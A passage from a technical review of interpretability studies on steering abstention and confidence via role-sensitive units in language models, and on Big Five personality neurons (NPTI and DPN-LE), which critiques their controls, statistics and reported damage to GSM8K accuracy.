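In all three formats, the expert answers more questions but is no more accurate on them, so the conclusion about knowledge holds when the order changes. The gap in abstention, however, is 38 points in the main format and only 12 in the chat format. The chat format also leaves out the word "honest", which may matter because an honest non-expert should admit ignorance. Abstaining may therefore just be part of playing the role.

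High abstention rates are also far from universal. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to MMLU without assigning a role. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it on only 1.4% to 2.4% of the questions. On true-or-false logic problems, the same models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and they chose an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" at nearly the same rate when that was the extra option. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems on which they had chosen it, compared with 50% for guessing. Abstention is therefore a poor measure of what a model doesn't know, with or without a role.

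### Selecting the units

To find the units behind the difference, Huang and colleagues used the questions on which the two roles gave different answers, 4,900 pairs in all. They scored each residual dimension i at layer l by its activity at the last token:

δₗ[i] = average over the pairs of (hₗ[i] as expert − hₗ[i] as non-expert)

The steering vector keeps these differences for the top 0.5% of dimensions, about 20 per layer in Llama 3 8B, and α sets the vector's strength.

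The 0.5% cutoff came from trying different shares of the dimensions. The non-expert's accuracy improved as the vector included more of them, but the gains levelled off at around 0.5%.

The team chose the layers by comparing the residual stream under the two roles. The streams were nearly identical in the early layers, diverged in the middle and partly converged again towards the end. The team also tried steering one layer at a time on four MMLU subjects, which began to work at around layer 11. They chose layers 11 to 19 for Llama 3 8B and a similar middle range for Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

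Because only questions with different answers were kept and the non-expert abstains much more, most of the 4,900 pairs probably combine an "E" from the non-expert with another letter from the expert. The model also prepares its output in the residual stream at the last token, so some of the selected dimensions may respond to the upcoming "E" rather than to any hesitation that leads to it. Restricting the intervention to the middle layers makes this less likely, since the final choice of letter takes shape later, but does not rule it out.

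Two other results make it unlikely that the vector affects only the choice of letter. Adding it also raised the model's confidence on questions with no fifth option. The team also asked Llama 3 8B, with no role assigned, to rate from 0 to 9 how willing it was to reason about a question, and steering raised the average rating from about 4.9 to 7.6.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They built a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They compared 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which it only slightly did, and balanced the two groups by which option the model chose. Although they used no abstentions to build the vector, moving from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push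 towards high confidence cut the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%.

### Steering in both directions

The sparse vector that Huang and colleagues built has an effect of similar size. Adding it with α = 4 cut the non-expert's abstention rate from 44.77% to 3.73%, below the expert's rate, while subtracting it raised abstention to 65.13%. Adding the vector also raised the non-expert's overall accuracy from 38.65% to 63.22%, almost exactly the expert's score, but lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered from 69.33% to 65.45%.

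The team also tracked individual questions. Of all the questions, 19.8% went from abstention to a correct answer and 13.2% from abstention to a wrong one. These add up to 33.0%, but the abstention rate fell by 41.0 points. Every question that leaves the abstention group must end up either right or wrong, and any that joined the group would only widen the discrepancy, so these figures leave at least 8 points of the drop unexplained.

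The discrepancy may come from different averaging. The headline rates are averages over MMLU's subjects, which vary in size, so counting every question equally could give a smaller fall. The transitions may also come from a run with a different steering strength. Either way, the discrepancy barely affects the main argument, because 60% of the newly answered questions were right by both the transition figures (19.8 out of 33.0) and the headline figures (24.6 points of extra correct answers out of 41.0). Steering recovers many correct answers that the non-expert had withheld, but it also adds two wrong answers for every three right ones.

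The vector also works on questions and roles that played no part in building it. That matters because Huang and colleagues do not report setting aside separate MMLU-E questions for testing. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions to which they again added "I am not sure":

| Role | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
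|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 43.9% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 80.5% |
| Person | 36.5% | 0.1% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Student | 28.8% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 81.3% |
| Expert | 3.2% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 82.2% |

The roles differ greatly before steering and are almost indistinguishable afterwards. This is strong evidence that the vector controls willingness to answer multiple-choice questions in general. It is also a reason to doubt that the vector has much to do with experts in particular, since it has the same effect on the student and "person" roles.

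Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found similar evidence without using roles. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, they computed separate steering vectors for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional and a harmful request. In Qwen3-4B, steering with the vector for one reason also changed abstention for the others, mainly in the middle layers, while random vectors had no effect. A non-expert prompt may just be another way to trigger this shared tendency to abstain.

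How the vector reduces abstention is less clear. The model might become more confident in its answers, or it might require less confidence before answering. Huang and colleagues describe the effect as a lower decision threshold, but they also report a rise in confidence, and their experiments do not separate the two. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate them in Gemma 3 27B, and attributed 67% of their vector's effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But their measure of confidence includes the fall in the probability of the abstention option, which comes close to counting the outcome as its own cause, so the decision rule's true share could well be larger.

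### Are 20 dimensions special?

Huang and colleagues compared the sparse vector with random dimensions, the full difference vector, a vector based on principal component analysis, and dimensions chosen by a t-test. The full vector, which uses all 4,096 dimensions in a layer, also produced high accuracy, but it brought abstention close to zero, which the team considers too aggressive. The principal-component vector, which follows the directions in which activity varies most, did worse than the sparse one. From this they conclude that a compact, specialised set of units carries confidence.

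The t-test result weakens that conclusion. A t-test divides each dimension's average difference by its variability across questions, so a small but consistent difference can outrank a large and erratic one. Steering with the dimensions chosen by t-test worked almost as well as steering with those that had the largest average differences. The two lists may overlap heavily, in which case we learn little from the comparison. If they don't, at least two different sets of dimensions can steer the model's confidence, so neither is the only set that controls it.

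There is a simple explanation for why so few dimensions are enough. The sparse vector is a copy of the full one with most of its entries set to zero, so it still points partly in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them depends only on how much of the full vector's squared length the retained dimensions hold:

cosine = √(share of squared length retained)

push along the full vector = α × (share of squared length retained)

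If the 20 largest dimensions hold a quarter of the squared length, the cosine is 0.5, and the sparse vector at α = 4 pushes the model exactly as far along the full direction as the full vector does at α = 1, the strength the team used in its single-layer tests. The real share could be higher or lower. But a signal spread over thousands of dimensions could produce the same result if a few of them had unusually large differences.

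The top 20 dimensions (0.5%) are the ones with the largest differences, so a vector built from 20 random dimensions, each with its own difference, would be much shorter. A random vector is a fair control only if it has the same length as the real one. A better test would be to steer with the other 99.5% of the dimensions. If that worked just as well, the signal would be widely distributed, and the top 20 would only be a convenient way to control it.

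### When removal makes the model answer more

To test whether these units are necessary, Huang and colleagues set them to zero. Zeroing the units in the middle layers cut the non-expert's abstention rate from 44.77% to 23.25% and lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU by 2.4 points. Zeroing the selected units in every layer lowered that accuracy by about 15 points.

Huang and colleagues describe the units as a system that moves the model from hesitation to action, and compare them to dopamine, which supplies the motivation to commit to a choice. Removing a source of motivation should make a model hesitate more, so the first result, in which the model answered more, is surprising.

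The explanation probably depends on how zero compares with these units' usual values. For example, an invented unit might average −1.0 when the model plays a non-expert and −0.1 when it plays an expert, with higher values favouring answering. Zeroing the unit would raise its value by 1.0 for the non-expert and 0.1 for the expert, making both more willing to answer, the non-expert much more so. The unit's normal effect would then be to make the non-expert less willing to answer, rather than to make the expert more decisive.

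The expert's results fit this account. After the ablation, the gap in abstention between the two roles was 19.2 points, which puts the expert's abstention at about 4%, down from 6.9%. It should have risen if the expert needed these units to answer, so the ablation gives no sign that they are necessary for willingness to answer. At most, they are partly necessary for the non-expert's reluctance, with a necessity score of 1 − 23.25/44.77, or 0.48.

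The ablation reduced the gap between the roles from 37.9 points to 19.2, so about half of it remained. The role prompt must therefore also affect abstention by other routes, such as other dimensions, other layers, or the same dimensions after later layers write to them again. Steering the selected units can still override the role almost completely, but it adds four times the average difference, which is a much stronger intervention than removing what the units contained.

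Even the claim that the selected units are partly necessary for abstention is uncertain, because the zeroing experiment has no random control. Damage alone could make a model abstain less, for instance by weakening its understanding of the honesty instruction or the purpose of the fifth option. The 2.4-point loss on ordinary MMLU shows that zeroing did a little damage. Zeroing 20 other dimensions per layer, matched for typical activity, would show how much of the fall in abstention is specific to the selected units.

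The 15-point loss has several possible causes. Zeroing the selected units in all 32 layers interferes with the early layers that process the question and the final layers that prepare the answer, as well as the middle layers. The lists may also include outlier dimensions that the model needs for everything. The middle-layer ablation is more informative because the model can still do most of the exam.

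Activation patching, which would swap the values of these dimensions between the two roles, would be even more informative. If these dimensions account for the difference between the roles, the expert's values should make the non-expert abstain less, and the non-expert's values should make the expert abstain more. Zeroing cannot test the second prediction because it shifts abstention in the same direction for both roles.

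### Steering without a role

Huang and colleagues also applied the vector with no role prompt and no option to abstain. They report that a positive push improves reasoning and harms factual accuracy, while a negative push makes the model more truthful. The gains in reasoning are small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the text gives an improvement of 12.1%, but the table shows a rise from 31.9% to 32.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 33.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3 8B. Neither rise is close to 12.1% in percentage points or relative terms. Decoding is deterministic, so a second run would give the same score, but a one-point gain might disappear on different questions.

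The effect on factual accuracy varies by model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and FACTOR whether it prefers a true statement to false alternatives:

| Model | Test | α = −4 | No steering | α = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 51.3% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | FACTOR | 72.8% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 45.9% | 46.3% | 45.9% |
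| Mistral 7B | FACTOR | 68.0% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA (MC1) | 65.2% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | FACTOR | 69.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |

Llama 3 8B fits the description best. In Qwen3 8B, the supposedly cautious direction lowered both scores, with a 6.4-point drop on FACTOR, as well as all five reasoning scores. Steering towards hesitation therefore does not reliably make a model more truthful.

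These results also indicate that the vector changes more than the model's confidence or willingness to answer. The positive push lowered Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score by five points even though the model had no way to abstain, so it must have changed which option ranked first. A lower threshold for answering would not have done this, because the model would still choose the option with the highest probability. Greater confidence would not have done it either if it only exaggerated the existing differences between options.

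Steering Mistral 7B made its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, much more certain, while accuracy fell from 31.7% to 28.3%. Huang and colleagues call this "unwarranted certainty" and treat it as a safety risk. The result is good evidence that steering can raise a model's confidence without adding knowledge. This effect would be a serious flaw in any system that used such a vector to make a model sound more helpful.

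The team also looked for changes in free text, using 300 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They counted assertive phrases such as "therefore", hedges such as "maybe", and self-corrections such as "wait", and combined them into a confidence ratio:

confidence ratio = assertive phrases ÷ (hedges + self-corrections + 1)

For Llama 3 8B, the ratio rose from 0.91 at α = −4 to 1.08 without steering and 1.37 at α = +4. But hedges also became more common, rising from 7 to 13 to 22 over the 300 problems. Hedges were so rare that the ratio mostly reflects the number of assertive phrases, which rose from 279 to 427. Longer answers could have produced more of both. The Qwen3 8B results provide better support, since hedges fell from 722 to 539 and self-corrections from 1,245 to 1,042 between the two extremes, but the ratio rose only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.33.

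### Transfer to base models

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training, often called instruction tuning, that teaches it to follow requests. Huang and colleagues took the vectors from their tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models, which were playing the non-expert. They compared the results with those of vectors made from the base models themselves:

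| Base model | Measure | No steering | Base model's own vector | Tuned model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Abstention | 61.2% | 42.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 20.7% | 29.1% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Abstention | 94.9% | 84.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 3.3% | 8.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Abstention | 18.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | 57.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |

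The tuned model's vector worked better in all three, although the difference was small in Qwen3 8B. Most of the gain in accuracy again came from answering more questions. After steering, accuracy on the questions answered fell from 53% to 51% in the Llama base model and from 64% to 45% in Mistral.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the control mechanism already exists after pre-training and that instruction tuning sharpens it. The best evidence that it exists before tuning is that the base models' vectors reduced abstention. The claim that tuning sharpens it is less secure because the vectors contain raw differences, so the same α gives a stronger push if the two roles differ more in the tuned model. The tuned vector might then have a larger effect because it is longer, not because it points in a better direction. Scaling both vectors to the same length would settle this.

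If a tuned model's vector can steer a base model, that is also only weak evidence that tuning left the mechanism in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests transferred from tuned models to base models but worked poorly the other way. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the tuned model's own refusal vector made it refuse every harmless request in the test, whereas the base model's vector made it refuse only 8%. The two vectors also had little similarity, and Du and colleagues concluded that tuning had changed the refusal direction. A base model can therefore respond to a vector that differs substantially from its own. The work on role-sensitive units still lacks a test of whether a base model's vector can steer a tuned model.

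### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether much larger models, or models that route each token through only some of their parts, have similar units. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a full-width confidence vector works in a model with 27 billion parameters, but they did not test a sparse vector or use roles.

A larger model may also abstain too rarely for the experiment to work. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, even though they had told it in the prompt that some might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4 on true-or-false problems and found that the larger instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" less often. A non-expert prompt might still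 make such models less willing to answer, but given these results, a 40-point drop from steering is unlikely to be typical.

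## Big Five personality neurons: two methods and a dispute over damage

Personality research improves on the doctor and expert experiments by using MLP neurons, which are individually more likely than residual dimensions to represent something, and by scoring the persona in the model's own writing instead of inferring it from exam answers. But two teams disagree about the side effects. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, report that changing Llama 3 8B's personality lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by at most 4.1 percentage points. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, applied the same method to the same model and measured losses of 5 to 66 points.

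Both teams use the Big Five, a model from psychology that describes personality with five traits. Each trait is a scale between two opposite poles:

| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to new experiences | practical, conventional, fond of routine |
| Conscientiousness | organised, disciplined, reliable | spontaneous, casual about obligations |
| Extraversion | outgoing, energetic, talkative | reserved, quiet, happy alone |
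| Agreeableness | cooperative, trusting, considerate | competitive, sceptical, blunt |
| Neuroticism | anxious, moody, easily stressed | calm, resilient, even-tempered |

Directly comparing personalities at opposite poles of a trait, such as an extravert and an introvert, should cancel out neurons that respond to any personality description. Other teams have studied the same traits with different methods. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, look for neurons that respond to the traits as concepts, and Ye et al., in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, prune the model's weights.

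### How NPTI selects and edits neurons

Deng and colleagues call their method Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI). They first built a dataset, PersonalityBench, with about 36,000 questions for each trait. GPT-4o wrote the questions by combining items from a standard personality questionnaire with everyday topics such as travel or money. One example is whether you would rather join a group fitness class or exercise alone at home.

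The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the questions under descriptions of both poles, such as "You are an extraverted person who thrives in social settings" and its introverted counterpart.
2. For each MLP neuron, the researchers count the share of generated tokens on which the neuron fires, meaning that its activity is above zero.
3. They subtract the low-pole share from the high-pole share. A difference above 10 percentage points puts the neuron on the high-pole list, and one below −10 puts it on the low-pole list.
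4. The model then answers new questions with no personality description, while NPTI boosts the neurons on one list and silences those on the other.

In Llama 3, a neuron's activity is the product of two match scores. NPTI counts and edits only the first score, n, after the network has applied an activation function called SiLU. This function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. The rule for a neuron with a difference δ is:

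weight: f(δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (|δ| − 0.15)))

boosting: new n = n + γ × a₉₅ × f(δ)

silencing: new n = min(0, n)

Here γ is the strength, which Deng and colleagues set to 1.4, and a₉₅ is the neuron's 95th-percentile value, which it exceeds on only 5% of tokens.

Suppose a neuron fires on 62% of tokens when the model plays an extravert and on 45% when it plays an introvert. The difference is 0.17, which puts the neuron on the extraversion list with a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55. If the neuron's 95th percentile activation is 0.8, the boost is 1.4 × 0.8 × 0.55, or about 0.62. An activation of 0.30 then becomes 0.92, and one of −0.10 becomes 0.52. To make the model introverted instead, NPTI would silence this neuron, so 0.30 would become 0 and −0.10 would not change.

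The boost is much stronger than the role prompt's effect. The extravert description raised the neuron's firing rate from 45% to 62%. Adding 0.62 to n raises the rate to 100%, since n never falls below −0.28, and adds about three quarters of a near-maximum value at every token. Even a neuron that barely passes the 10% cutoff gets a weight of 0.38. NPTI therefore exaggerates one side of the state that the prompt produced and deletes the other, rather than recreating that state.

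The rule also does not account for the second match score. When that score is negative, boosting the first makes the neuron push the residual stream away from its value vector, so a boosted neuron may push in opposite directions on different tokens.

An NPTI intervention on Llama 3 8B edits 43,363 neurons on average, or about 9% of the model's 458,752. It uses two lists of neurons for each trait, one for each pole, and Zheng and colleagues counted between 10,278 and 31,790 neurons per list. Many of these neurons probably have little to do with personality. The method measures firing on the tokens the model writes, so a neuron that fires on exclamation marks could pass the cutoff just because an extravert's answers contain more of them.

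### How well NPTI controls the traits

For testing, Deng and colleagues wrote roughly 90 further questions per trait and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5. The scale is reversed for the low pole, so a rating of 2 for extraversion counts as 6 − 2, or 4, for introversion (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Personas*). The trait score is the sum of the scores for the two poles, with a maximum of 10.

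A model with no intervention scores about 6 on this scale, because a rating of x at one pole is 6 − x at the other. Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 5.99 in Qwen2.5-7B with the intervention strength at zero. The useful range is therefore only four points, from 6 to 10, so small differences matter more than they seem to.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with fluency on a similar ten-point scale:

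| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word prompt | 6.31 | 9.24 | 9.50 | 9.72 | 7.18 | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.21 | 9.24 | 9.46 | 9.68 | 9.54 | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| NPTI | 8.50 | 9.25 | 9.86 | 9.64 | 9.92 | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.66 | 9.23 | 9.86 | 9.87 | 9.42 | 9.61 | 9.84 |

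NPTI clearly changes the model's personality, and the text stays fluent, but its average score is the same as that of a detailed prompt containing a paragraph that describes the personality. NPTI's scores vary less from answer to answer (a variance of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the detailed prompt). Five human judges ranked the two methods almost equally, at 2.27 and 2.32, where lower is better. Results in other models were mixed. In Mistral 7B, for example, NPTI scored 7.43 for agreeableness, while the one-word prompt scored 8.46.

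PersonalityBench may also be easy. Wei and colleagues point out that several methods already score close to the maximum. An answer can earn a high rating by naming the trait, and one of NPTI's published examples includes the words "As an introvert, I prefer quieter environments".

NPTI did worse on a different test. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, interviewed Llama 3.1 8B with a personality questionnaire and had a GPT model score its replies from 1 to 5. Across strengths of up to 2.0 in both directions, NPTI moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. The unmodified model scored 4.24, so NPTI could make it less agreeable but not more so. Their own method, which adds the weight changes from fine-tuning on a trait, moved the score between 1.1 and 4.9. The model and questions differ from the original experiment's, but the result makes it harder to treat NPTI's neuron lists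 as general controls for a trait.

### Two measurements of the same damage

Deng and colleagues tested general ability with GSM8K, the instruction-following test IFEval, and CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday multiple-choice questions. Most scores fell slightly. Low openness reduced GSM8K accuracy the most, from 77.9% to 73.8%. The largest loss on any test was 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA, for high neuroticism, and the researchers found that the model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations in those answers. High conscientiousness raised every score a little, apparently because the model explained its reasoning in more detail.

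Zheng and colleagues reran NPTI on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the strength at 1.4 for every trait. Their unmodified model scored 75.4%, and with low openness it scored 9.3%. The table gives the changes in GSM8K accuracy from both papers, in percentage points, along with the combined length of each trait's two lists:

| Trait | Neurons on both lists | Original, high pole | Original, low pole | Re-test, high pole | Re-test, low pole |
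|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59,983 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −17.6 | −66.0 |
| Extraversion | 51,946 | −1.2 | −3.4 | −14.6 | −60.3 |
| Agreeableness | 42,091 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −15.1 | −33.2 |
| Neuroticism | 35,524 | −2.4 | −0.5 | −27.6 | −15.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 27,275 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −29.3 |

The two sets of results differ by a factor of ten or more in most rows, but the ten conditions rank in nearly the same order of damage, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean an identical order). In both sets, the five most damaging conditions are low openness, low extraversion, low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. This agreement would be surprising if one team had simply made a mistake. It seems more likely that both measured the same effect, either at different strengths or with tests of different sensitivity.

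The five most damaging personalities are the ones least like a helpful assistant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low poles do more harm because the model has to suppress its usual style. For neuroticism, the high pole does more harm, which fits this account if the model's usual style is calm.

The number of edited neurons also matters. In both papers, the damage averaged over each trait's two poles ranks the traits in the same order as the number of neurons edited, from openness with the most to conscientiousness with the fewest. Five traits is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if much of the damage came from editing a large share of the network, regardless of what the neurons do.

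### Possible causes of the gap

Strength explains part of the gap, at least for openness. Deng and colleagues report a strength of 1.4, but their charts show that they tuned each trait separately. For openness, they tried only strengths from 0.4 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best trait score among those that kept the text about as fluent as a prompt would. A strength of 1.4 is more than 50% above the highest value they tried, so the 66-point loss probably comes from a much heavier intervention than the one behind the published trait score.

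However, strength can't explain all of the difference in losses. For agreeableness, the original paper also appears to use 1.4, yet the losses are 1.1 and 3.2 points in one paper and 15.1 and 33.2 in the other.

The prompt is another likely cause. Deng and colleagues say they followed the official Llama configuration for GSM8K, and Meta's published score for this model comes from a prompt with eight worked examples. Zheng and colleagues do not give their prompt. Worked examples show the model how to lay out a solution and state its answer, which could help a steered model keep to that format. Without them, a model pushed towards a closed or introverted personality might give a curt reply with no working, or decline to answer. With Wei and colleagues' method, low openness sometimes made the model refuse to engage. On GSM8K, a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model can still do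 the arithmetic.

The other tests by Zheng and colleagues also indicate that the model still worked. With low openness at 1.4, exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 66.4% to 54.9%. A model that could no longer produce coherent language would score far lower. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, although the unmodified model scored only 13.0%, so a large drop was impossible. Both tests need only short answers, whereas a GSM8K solution takes several steps, and an error in any of them can make the final answer wrong. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 94.5% of the time, it solves 75% of the problems. If per-step accuracy falls to 62%, it solves 9%. Moderate damage could therefore produce a very low GSM8K score, but so could refusals or missing answers, and only the model's outputs would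 show which occurred.

It is also unclear whether the re-test reproduced NPTI correctly. Zheng and colleagues measured the 66-point loss on their own implementation but copied NPTI's trait and fluency scores from the original paper. If their version at 1.4 had also produced a trait score of about 9.4 and a fluency score of about 9.9, the loss would be much stronger evidence against the method.

The published code does not resolve the dispute over damage. The README for RUCAIBox's *NPTI*, the original team's repository, lists scripts for finding the neurons, generating answers with edited neurons and scoring personality, but none for GSM8K. The repository includes the neuron lists with their 95th percentiles, so another team could apply the same edit under both kinds of prompt.

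Wei and colleagues provide a third measurement, using a modified method. Their system, IRIS, sorts questions into 30 topics such as travel or philosophy, makes separate neuron lists for each topic with NPTI's 10% cutoff, and gives more weight to the topics that resemble the current question. Their unmodified Llama 3 8B scored 78.8% on GSM8K. The worst result was 69.3%, again for low openness, and the average loss over the ten conditions was 3.5 points. These results are closer to the original paper's than to the re-test's, and they show that boosting thousands of personality neurons doesn't always destroy a model's arithmetic.

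The evidence suggests that NPTI does real but usually moderate harm, and that the harm rises steeply with strength or without worked examples. The 66-point figure should not count as the harm done by NPTI as its inventors used it. The 4-point figure does not show that the neurons are specific to personality, since it may be low largely because the test was easy.

### DPN-LE: fewer neurons, smaller changes

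Zheng and colleagues blame the damage on the number of neurons edited and propose a method that edits far fewer, Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing (DPN-LE). It takes the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions for each trait and pairs each question with a high-pole and a low-pole description. It then records every MLP neuron's full activity, the product of both match scores, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A neuron that responds only to words in the answer therefore can't be selected, but one that responds to words in the description can.

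For each neuron, the method calculates two quantities:

s = average activity with high-pole descriptions − average activity with low-pole descriptions

d = s ÷ pooled standard deviation

The second is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, which compares the difference between two groups with the variation within them. DPN-LE keeps a neuron if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is in the top 0.5%. Three invented neurons show how the criteria work together, assuming that the cutoff for |s| is 1.0:

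| Neuron | s | Standard deviation | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 | rejected, too small |
| K | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 | kept |
| L | 1.20 | 3.00 | 0.4 | rejected, too inconsistent |

In Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 72 neurons in each of layers 12 to 31, or some 1,400 per trait. DPN-LE then adds γ × s to each neuron to raise the trait and subtracts it to lower it. This is a form of steering, very similar to the sparse vector that Huang and colleagues used for experts, but applied inside the feed-forward blocks. A weighted version multiplies each neuron's adjustment by a number between 0.75 and 1, with the highest values for the largest effect sizes.

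The reported benefits are largest on GSM8K. At a strength of 0.8, scores fell by an average of 7.1 points for high poles and 5.9 for low poles with the weighted version, compared with 16.0 and 40.8 in the team's re-test of NPTI. Some of the weighted version's losses were still large, at 17.9 points for low extraversion and 11.4 for high neuroticism.

On the other two tests, the advantage mostly disappears. The weighted version lost 4.0 and 5.9 points on TriviaQA, compared with 5.1 and 6.5 for NPTI. The unweighted version did worse than both, losing 6.2 and 8.2. For high poles on HotpotQA, NPTI gained half a point while the weighted version lost one point. The case for DPN-LE therefore depends on GSM8K, where the NPTI results are in dispute. Deng and colleagues reported that NPTI lost an average of only 1.8 points on that test, less than DPN-LE lost at a reduced strength.

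### Why effect size alone does not isolate a trait

For openness, 5,799 of the 14,336 neurons (40.5%) in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B reach an effect size of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally consider large. Raising the cutoff to 1.0 still leaves 30.4%. The other four traits range from 21.4% for agreeableness to 29.2% for neuroticism. In the corresponding layer of Qwen2.5-7B, half of the neurons meet the cutoff for openness.

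These neurons can't all be specific to one trait. The five trait lists for layer 12 contain 20,675 entries in total, but the layer has only 14,336 neurons, so many neurons must be on more than one list.

The measurement makes large effect sizes likely because every prompt ends with the same word and punctuation. This limits how much a neuron's activity varies at that point, and a small standard deviation turns a slight difference into a large d. The descriptions of the two poles also differ in more than the trait: "creative" and "curious" are more flattering than "conventional", so a neuron that responds to praise could be mistaken for one that tracks openness, and perhaps agreeableness too. Even at a d of 0.8, the readings for the two poles overlap considerably. If a neuron's activity follows a bell curve in each group, a random high-pole reading is higher than a random low-pole reading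 only about 71% of the time.

Adding the magnitude criterion makes the list much shorter but doesn't solve the specificity problem. Even for the noisiest traits, more than 96% of the neurons in the top 0.5% by magnitude also passed the effect-size test. The selection therefore depends almost entirely on magnitude, which tends to favour highly active neurons.

Zheng and colleagues call the selected neurons "trait-exclusive", but the neurons are exclusive only between the two poles of one trait. This follows from the definition, since the difference s can't be both positive and negative. To show that a neuron belongs to openness alone, they would have to compare its response across traits. They do not report how much the five final lists overlap.

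Another reason the small number of neurons is weak evidence of localisation is that the effect levelled off at around 0.5%. At a strength of 1.0, editing the top 0.1% of neurons gave an average trait score of 7.55, the top 0.5% gave 8.59, and the top 3% gave 8.68, with a sharp loss of fluency. The signal could still be widely distributed, as with the sparse vector of Huang and colleagues, whose effect levelled off at a similar point.

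### Control and ability at different strengths

DPN-LE's headline results come from different settings. The average trait score of 9.11 uses the best strength for each trait and pole, from 0.8 to 1.5, while the ability tests use 0.8 throughout. A sweep over strengths gives the trait score at that setting:

| Strength | Trait score | Fluency | Trait score, weighted | Fluency, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
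| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 7.12 | 10.00 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 7.84 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 9.63 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 8.68 | 8.84 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 8.66 | 6.58 |
| Best for each condition | 9.11 | 9.08 | 9.10 | 9.03 |

A model with no intervention scores 6, so a score of 8.02 is a shift of about 2 points and 9.11 is a shift of about 3.1. The ability tests therefore measured the side effects of roughly two thirds of the full reported change, or about 59% for the weighted version. Reaching the full change reduces fluency much more, and probably reduces accuracy more as well.

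In three conditions, the high poles of extraversion, neuroticism and openness, the unweighted version's best strength is 0.8, so its trait scores and ability tests use the same strength. DPN-LE lost 6.0, 18.8 and 15.6 points on GSM8K in these conditions, while the NPTI re-test lost 14.6, 27.6 and 17.6. DPN-LE still does better, but its average loss is 13.5 points against NPTI's 19.9, a much smaller gap than the overall results suggest, and for openness there is little difference. The low poles, where DPN-LE has its greatest advantage, need strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 for their best trait scores, so the comparison there is between a weakened DPN-LE and NPTI at full strength or beyond.

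A fairer test would run both methods at a range of strengths, compare their GSM8K losses at the same trait score, and include a personality prompt. When Zheng and colleagues tested a detailed prompt, it scored 9.35 for traits and 9.90 for fluency, beating DPN-LE on both without changing any neurons. Neither team tested a model with such a prompt on GSM8K. If prompting the model to be closed or neurotic also lowered its GSM8K score, some of the apparent damage would be an effect of adopting that personality.

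### Missing controls

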